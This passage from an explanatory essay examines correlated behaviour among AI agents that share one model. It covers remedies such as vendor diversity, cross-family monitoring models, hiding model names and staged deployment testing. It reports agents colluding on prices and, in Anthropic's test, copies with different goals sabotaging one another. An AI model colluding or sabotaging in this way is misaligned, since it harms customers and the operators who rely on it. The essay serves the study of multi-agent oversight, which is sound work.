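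Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration most compelling. If everyone follows one algorithm that always picks the option with the best record, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another chance. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all give up on it, which Hedden and Raghavan prove for long enough periods in a simple model. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all employ the same person and have to try others. Much the same happened in the freight market, where shippers had to try newcomers with no ratings when other carriers were full.

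This defence depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan concede that where winning one prize doesn't rule out winning another, as with film awards, a shared ranking could give everything to one person. Reid and colleagues' main worry also involves no such exclusivity. When five agents check the same transaction for fraud, nothing forces the fifth to look where the other four didn't. The decision-makers in Hedden and Raghavan's models also don't talk, vote on one another or agree on prices, so the results don't ease concerns about collusion. They are still a good reason to ask what a group of agents competes for before calling its similarity dangerous.

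### More vendors, and when they make things worse

Little evidence supports using more vendors as a general remedy for monoculture. Doing so had no clear effect on freight, models from different developers share many errors, and the pricing market where sellers profited most combined two models.

Using a second model makes most sense for checking work. Anderson recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents always differ from theirs, ideally by being from another family. Even a modest drop in the correlation between their errors helps, because the monitor has to catch only some of the agents' mistakes. A second vendor should also limit the damage from a fault that affects only one model. Both benefits are inferences, since none of these studies tested them in a deployment.

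Companies also have a reason not to diversify. Ross and colleagues point out that each company wants the most capable model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

Adding other models to a single-model deployment can do harm. In the freight simulation, an all-Claude market would probably become more concentrated if GPT and Gemini shippers joined. A group whose agents reliably agree to truces might stop doing so if it admitted a model that escalates, though nobody has tried this with Anthropic's test. A model may also behave differently among other models, although the evidence for such drift in Emergence World is weak. Where traders have good information, replacing some with a model that responds less to mispricing should leave larger pricing errors.

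### Changing goals, labels and rules

Every trader in Ross and colleagues' market read the same false comments, so giving agents separate news sources is a more direct remedy for that market's failure. In theory, this should make their mistakes less alike even if they share a model, but the experiment didn't test this.

A company that wants variety among agents working on the same thing would do better to vary their methods or evidence than to give them incompatible instructions, because different goals are riskier. Keppo and colleagues found that an impatient seller lowers prices for customers, but Anthropic's three copies also had different goals, and they sabotaged one another. The outcomes differed because a shared program lacks the rules for rivalry that a market has.

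Hiding model names prevented camps in Del Giudice and colleagues' elections and takes almost no effort. It may not work for long against capable agents, which might recognise a model from its behaviour. *AgentTrace* (2026) sets out a related task for auditors, who have to infer an agent's hidden model from the actions it takes and the errors it encounters. Hiding names also conflicts with supervision, unless supervisors can still see them. Ross and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose which models they use, and Moltbook shows how little anyone can learn without such disclosure.

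Changing the market's rules has the best experimental support, but which information the market should reveal depends on who sees it. Showing shippers the remaining capacity spread them out. Showing sellers one another's prices can help them collude. The public listings board apparently had this effect in Anthropic's test, and the full price record did in Bichler and colleagues' market.

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it should test its agents with the models they will meet in deployment. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, isolated tests under realistic conditions, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. They warn that the extra oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems until it is removed. Without data on which agents meet, a company can't know the right mixture, so it would have to try several, including a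 population of copies and one for each major rival model. It would also have to repeat the tests, because Chinese labs' share of OpenRouter's tokens more than tripled in a year, and a mixture that was representative last winter may no longer be.
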